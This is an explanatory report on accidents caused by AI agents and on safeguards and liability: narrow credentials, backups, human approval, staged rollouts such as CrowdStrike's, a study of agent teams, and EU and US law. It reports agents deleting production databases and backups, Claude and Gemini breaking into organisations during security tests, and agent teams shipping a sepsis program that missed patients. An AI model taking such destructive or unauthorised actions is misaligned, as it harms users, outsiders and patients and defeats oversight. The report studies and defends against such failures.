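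The claim that society can recover from the accidents that remain has held up best. Grigorev and Crane got their data back, and Microsoft restored its email service in a day. The clear exception is military use, where an error can kill people before anyone can correct it.

On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about the outcome so far, but partly because several recoveries were lucky. The most likely result of careless misuse in the near future is a disruption lasting days, perhaps a very expensive one. Irreversible harm is much less likely, except in weapons and other systems that can kill quickly.

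The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely, just as 500 clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is safe. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so people have used such systems widely for about four years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be a 66% chance of four years without one. For most of that time, AI systems were also weaker and had less access than they do now.

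Resilience could fail if an accident also damaged the means of recovery. Microsoft's engineers could repair the email service because the fault had not affected their ability to diagnose it and write new code. If one model wrote a company's software, reviewed it, monitored it and diagnosed its failures, a single blind spot could affect all four jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because it would create single points of failure. Companies could create the same weakness without any restriction if they all chose the best model on the market.

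## Safeguards and legal responsibility

Grigorev and Crane recovered their data from copies they had not known about, but a company can't rely on having such copies. Safeguards either prevent a mistake or limit the damage it does. Most of the evidence for them comes from accidents in which one was missing, because hardly anyone has compared similar companies with and without a particular safeguard. But several are simple enough that it is fairly clear how they would have worked.

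### Limiting what an agent can damage

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do, and a short-lived one also limits when the agent can do it, because it expires soon after the job ends. If an agent needs access for one hour a week, a token that lasts all year works for 8,760 hours, while a new one-hour token for each job works for 52 hours in total. An agent that comes across one of these old one-hour tokens will almost always find that it has expired. An expired token would have prevented Crane's loss. Expiry doesn't protect anything during the job, though, because an agent can delete a database in seconds.

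Someone has to decide which permissions each job needs, and an agent that lacks one has to stop until a person grants it. A looming deadline makes it tempting to grant every permission. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at a healthcare technology company, says engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production either. That restriction would have stopped Amazon's agents from inheriting their operators' broad permissions, though someone still needs access when production breaks.

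An agent's mistakes in a separate test environment affect only a copy of the live system, but the company has to pay for that copy and keep it similar to the original. Yue's and Microsoft's tests both missed faults that appeared only at full scale or on different machines. A full copy of the live data is also a privacy risk, so companies often fill the test version with invented records. The separation fails if somebody leaves a production credential where the agent can find it, as PocketOS did in its staging environment.

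Delayed deletion hides data immediately but erases it later, so anyone who notices the loss in time can cancel the deletion. Railway's two-day delay costs little in storage and fits European privacy law, which generally gives companies a month to respond to an erasure request. A delay doesn't help if nobody opens the deleted table until the end of the year, or if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it, for example by giving every customer the same phone number.

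Backups protect against overwriting too, provided the agent can't reach them. A company can do this by keeping copies in a separate account whose credentials no agent holds, or in storage that can't be changed for a fixed period. The company also has to practise restoring them, which takes staff time. With one backup a night, an accident destroys 12 hours of work on average and 24 at worst. Backups don't help when the harm is outside the database, as with an email already sent or a ruling already signed.

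### When to ask a person

Another safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions, but approval easily becomes a formality, as it did for many of Claude Code's users.

One option is for agents to ask for approval only before irreversible steps. Suppose a user spends three seconds on each of an agent's 100 daily requests. If only one of those steps is irreversible, the user could spend the same five minutes reviewing that one. Claude Code's users do seem to read whole plans more carefully than single requests. But asking less often is not enough, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even before they had tired.

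The approval request also has to state what the action would do. Grigorev would probably have refused a request stating that the Terraform command would delete a database and its backups, including a table of 1.9 million rows. The software should take these facts from the live system rather than from the agent's description, because the agent may have made the same mistake as its user.

It is also hard to decide which steps are irreversible. Publishing a package that strangers will install is irreversible, though less obviously so than deleting a volume. Grigorev's agent did its damage in two steps, and the first, swapping a file, looked harmless. To test the idea, researchers could randomly assign programmers to approve either every step or only the irreversible ones, and count how many planted dangerous commands each group refused.

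After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review by a second person compulsory for production access. TechTarget reports a January 2026 survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning tools. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48% of respondents therefore distrusted the code but sometimes skipped the check. Another warning that AI makes mistakes would probably do little to change these developers' behavior, but a rule that blocks unreviewed changes would force someone to look.

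Code review takes experienced engineers' time, and more code means more to review. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that the volume may overwhelm human testers, who will turn to AI for help. Using AI is reasonable for finding ordinary bugs, but a reviewing model may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

Training is the least expensive of these measures, but the evidence for it is mixed. A workshop improved how students questioned a chatbot, yet the lawyer who merely removed the quotation marks from invented quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Training probably works better when people find out quickly that they have missed something. Airport X-ray machines occasionally show screeners fake images of weapons and alert them immediately if they miss one. An employer could do the same by planting a harmless fake command among an agent's requests,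 or a false citation in a draft, and telling the employee afterwards.

### Who checks when several agents share a job

Some companies give a job to a team of agents, which might be expected to catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of Claude agents were as careful as a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between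 them.

A team of AI agents had one manager and eight coders, each responsible for part of a program to detect sepsis. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. A company therefore can't use a team's results on one task to predict how it will do on another.

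Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, discover that it would miss patients, and try to fix it once they knew. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

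Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, was more effective. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points on average, enough to match a single agent, though this approach worked unevenly on two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

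All the agents were Claude models, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting goals. They also used the single agent's choice as the standard, though a hospital might weigh cost against missed cases differently. Still, the result resembles what happened with *Bryant v. State*, which several people could have looked up but nobody did. This gives some reason to think an office should make one named person responsible for checking citations, instead of telling everyone to be careful.

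### CrowdStrike and the update that skipped the stages

The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 shows how much a staged rollout can matter. AI is not known to have played a part, but companies that use AI to make changes faster depend on staged rollouts too.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows to watch for attacks, and a serious error there crashes the whole computer. In February 2024 the company added a new type of detection rule. According to The Hacker News (2024), the main fault was that the new type had 21 inputs but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. The defect had no effect at first because the early rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never had to look it up.

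CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). One of the new rules depended on a 21st input that was missing, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read it. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the rule because it assumed that all 21 inputs would be available. SecurityWeek lists a missing test among the causes.

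CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. But computers that kept crashing couldn't reliably download a correction, so technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by July 29.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it treated detection rules as content rather than software and sent them to every connected machine at once. The staged release of the program in February could not expose the defect because no rule yet used the 21st input, but a staged release of the July rule would have exposed it almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent that rule to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers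 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The company had reason to hurry, because such rules counter new kinds of attack and customers are exposed until they arrive. An hour's delay still seems worth accepting, and the stages could be shorter in a real emergency. CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops Falcon from reading beyond the inputs it has. The Stack reports that the company also planned to release each rule to a small test group, then to larger and larger ones, and gave customers more control over when they receive new rules.

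Companies can easily make the same mistake with AI agents. A line in an agent's standing instructions looks like text, not software, but changing it for thousands of agents at once changes what all of them do. A company should try the new line on a few agents first.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these safeguards into legal duties. From February 2, 2025, it required companies that supply or use AI systems to do what they could to ensure their staff had enough "AI literacy" for the work. It set no minimum training hours and required no exam. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a milder one, under which governments and the Commission would encourage companies to train their staff.

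The Act's rules on human oversight are stricter but cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or parts of critical infrastructure. The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies now probably face these later dates.

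The timetable would have made little difference to the cases of 2026, even if they had all happened in Europe. An agent that edits a small company's database or sorts an inbox is not normally high-risk under the Act, which also exempts military systems. The Act does cover AI that helps judges research and apply the law, so a European judge whose clerk drafted an order with AI might fall within its scope.

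The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. They can also reduce or refuse the award if the injured person was partly at fault.

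The directive would help few of the people described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. A person might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company such as PocketOS would not. The directive also excludes free open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business, so it might not cover some personal agents.

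The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue a careless supplier or user of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving agents have revived calls for such a law, including for harm during testing.

### Contracts and American law

Businesses that lose money mostly have to rely on their contracts, which AI suppliers write in their own favour. Under the terms of use that OpenAI adopted in December 2024, for example, users had to evaluate the accuracy of its output, with human review where appropriate, and OpenAI's liability was limited to $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a company like PocketOS usually can't.

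Contractual limits on liability do not always hold. Delta Air Lines said that the CrowdStrike crash had cost it about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said that the contract between them capped CrowdStrike's liability at a few million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such limits often do not cover. A contract also does not normally bind people who never agreed to it. But American courts are often reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a company they have no contract with, so someone who loses money because of another company's careless use of AI may have nobody to sue.

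The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so courts decide most cases under ordinary state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule doesn't settle who is responsible.

Members of Congress have proposed several conflicting federal rules on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products and let people sue when one causes harm. The bill's text, reproduced by Congress.wiki, says this would encourage safety and give developers more certainty, but Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy. According to VentureBeat (2025), the RISE Act would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained and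 specified their models, while leaving doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking the AI's output. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on November 19 that included incident reporting and civil penalties. The sponsors released a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even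 if Congress passed the bill at once.

The organisations that Claude and Gemini broke into during security tests are the clearest example of such third parties. Crane's position is less clear, because PocketOS had chosen to use the agent, though the car rental firms had not. The meaning of "unintended" would also matter, since Grigorev approved the command that deleted his database but did not intend the result.

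Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers a more modest bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards institute publish guidance on securing agents. Even voluntary guidance could affect lawsuits, because courts often consider accepted practice when deciding whether someone was careless.

*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a December hearing, Democrats signalled that they wanted new rules after the break-ins during testing, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. The Republicans are right about some kinds of misconduct, but the main federal law against hacking covers only intentional access, so it is poorly suited to a company that carelessly left a test connected to the internet.

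### Who should pay

American judges have long used a test of carelessness that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Somebody is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the loss it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that loss. Suppose a separate backup costs a company $600 a year, and without one it has a 1% chance each year of losing data worth $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so going without the backup is careless. The 1% is hard to estimate, because a risk looks larger to a court after the accident has happened.

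The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI, who that is depends on the mistake.

The user is usually best placed to prevent harm from unchecked advice. Leslie could easily have looked up her citations, whereas the company that made her software could not know which brief would contain a false one, or what the prosecutor meant to argue. If the company had to pay for every bad brief, lawyers would have less reason to read their own. But many users can't afford to compensate anyone, and an employee may not have had the time or training to check.

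The deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to work, decides what the system can access, keeps the backups and sets the deadlines. It can also buy insurance. Employers are generally already liable for careless work by their staff. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline could have tested the chatbot's answers, and the passenger had no reason to doubt them because they appeared on the airline's own website.

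Developers have the strongest responsibility for defaults and for how their models behave. If a million owners of an agent each spend half an hour finding and changing an unsafe setting, they spend 500,000 hours on something the developer could change once. The developer also hears about accidents from many customers, while each customer sees only its own. No customer could have made or corrected Anthropic's decision about how to train Mythos 5.

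Developer liability also has drawbacks. A developer that must pay for every customer's mistake will charge more, or remove useful features for careful and careless customers alike. Large AI companies could afford lawsuits more easily than Steinberger could have when he released OpenClaw. In a statement to Congress, the Institute for Law & AI supports liability as a way to compensate victims and encourage safety, but warns that existing law may sometimes penalise the wrong people.

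The deployer seems the best party for an injured outsider to claim from first, because it chose to use the AI and can usually prevent the worst damage by limiting access. It should then be able to recover part of the cost from a developer whose unsafe default or reckless model contributed to the harm. Most American states already divide damages by each party's share of the fault, so this would not require an entirely new kind of law. The arrangement would work badly if suppliers' contracts continued to limit what a small deployer can recover to a few months' fees.

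Courts can divide the blame only if they know what happened, and the records usually belong to the companies involved. Amazon and JPMorgan, for example, have not published enough to settle what caused their outages. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from the week of the November outages that might help. The bill would create a review board and introduce safeguards for the federal government's own agents. The board would be most useful if it could compel companies to hand over their logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major security failures until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, but it had no such power and relied on companies to cooperate.
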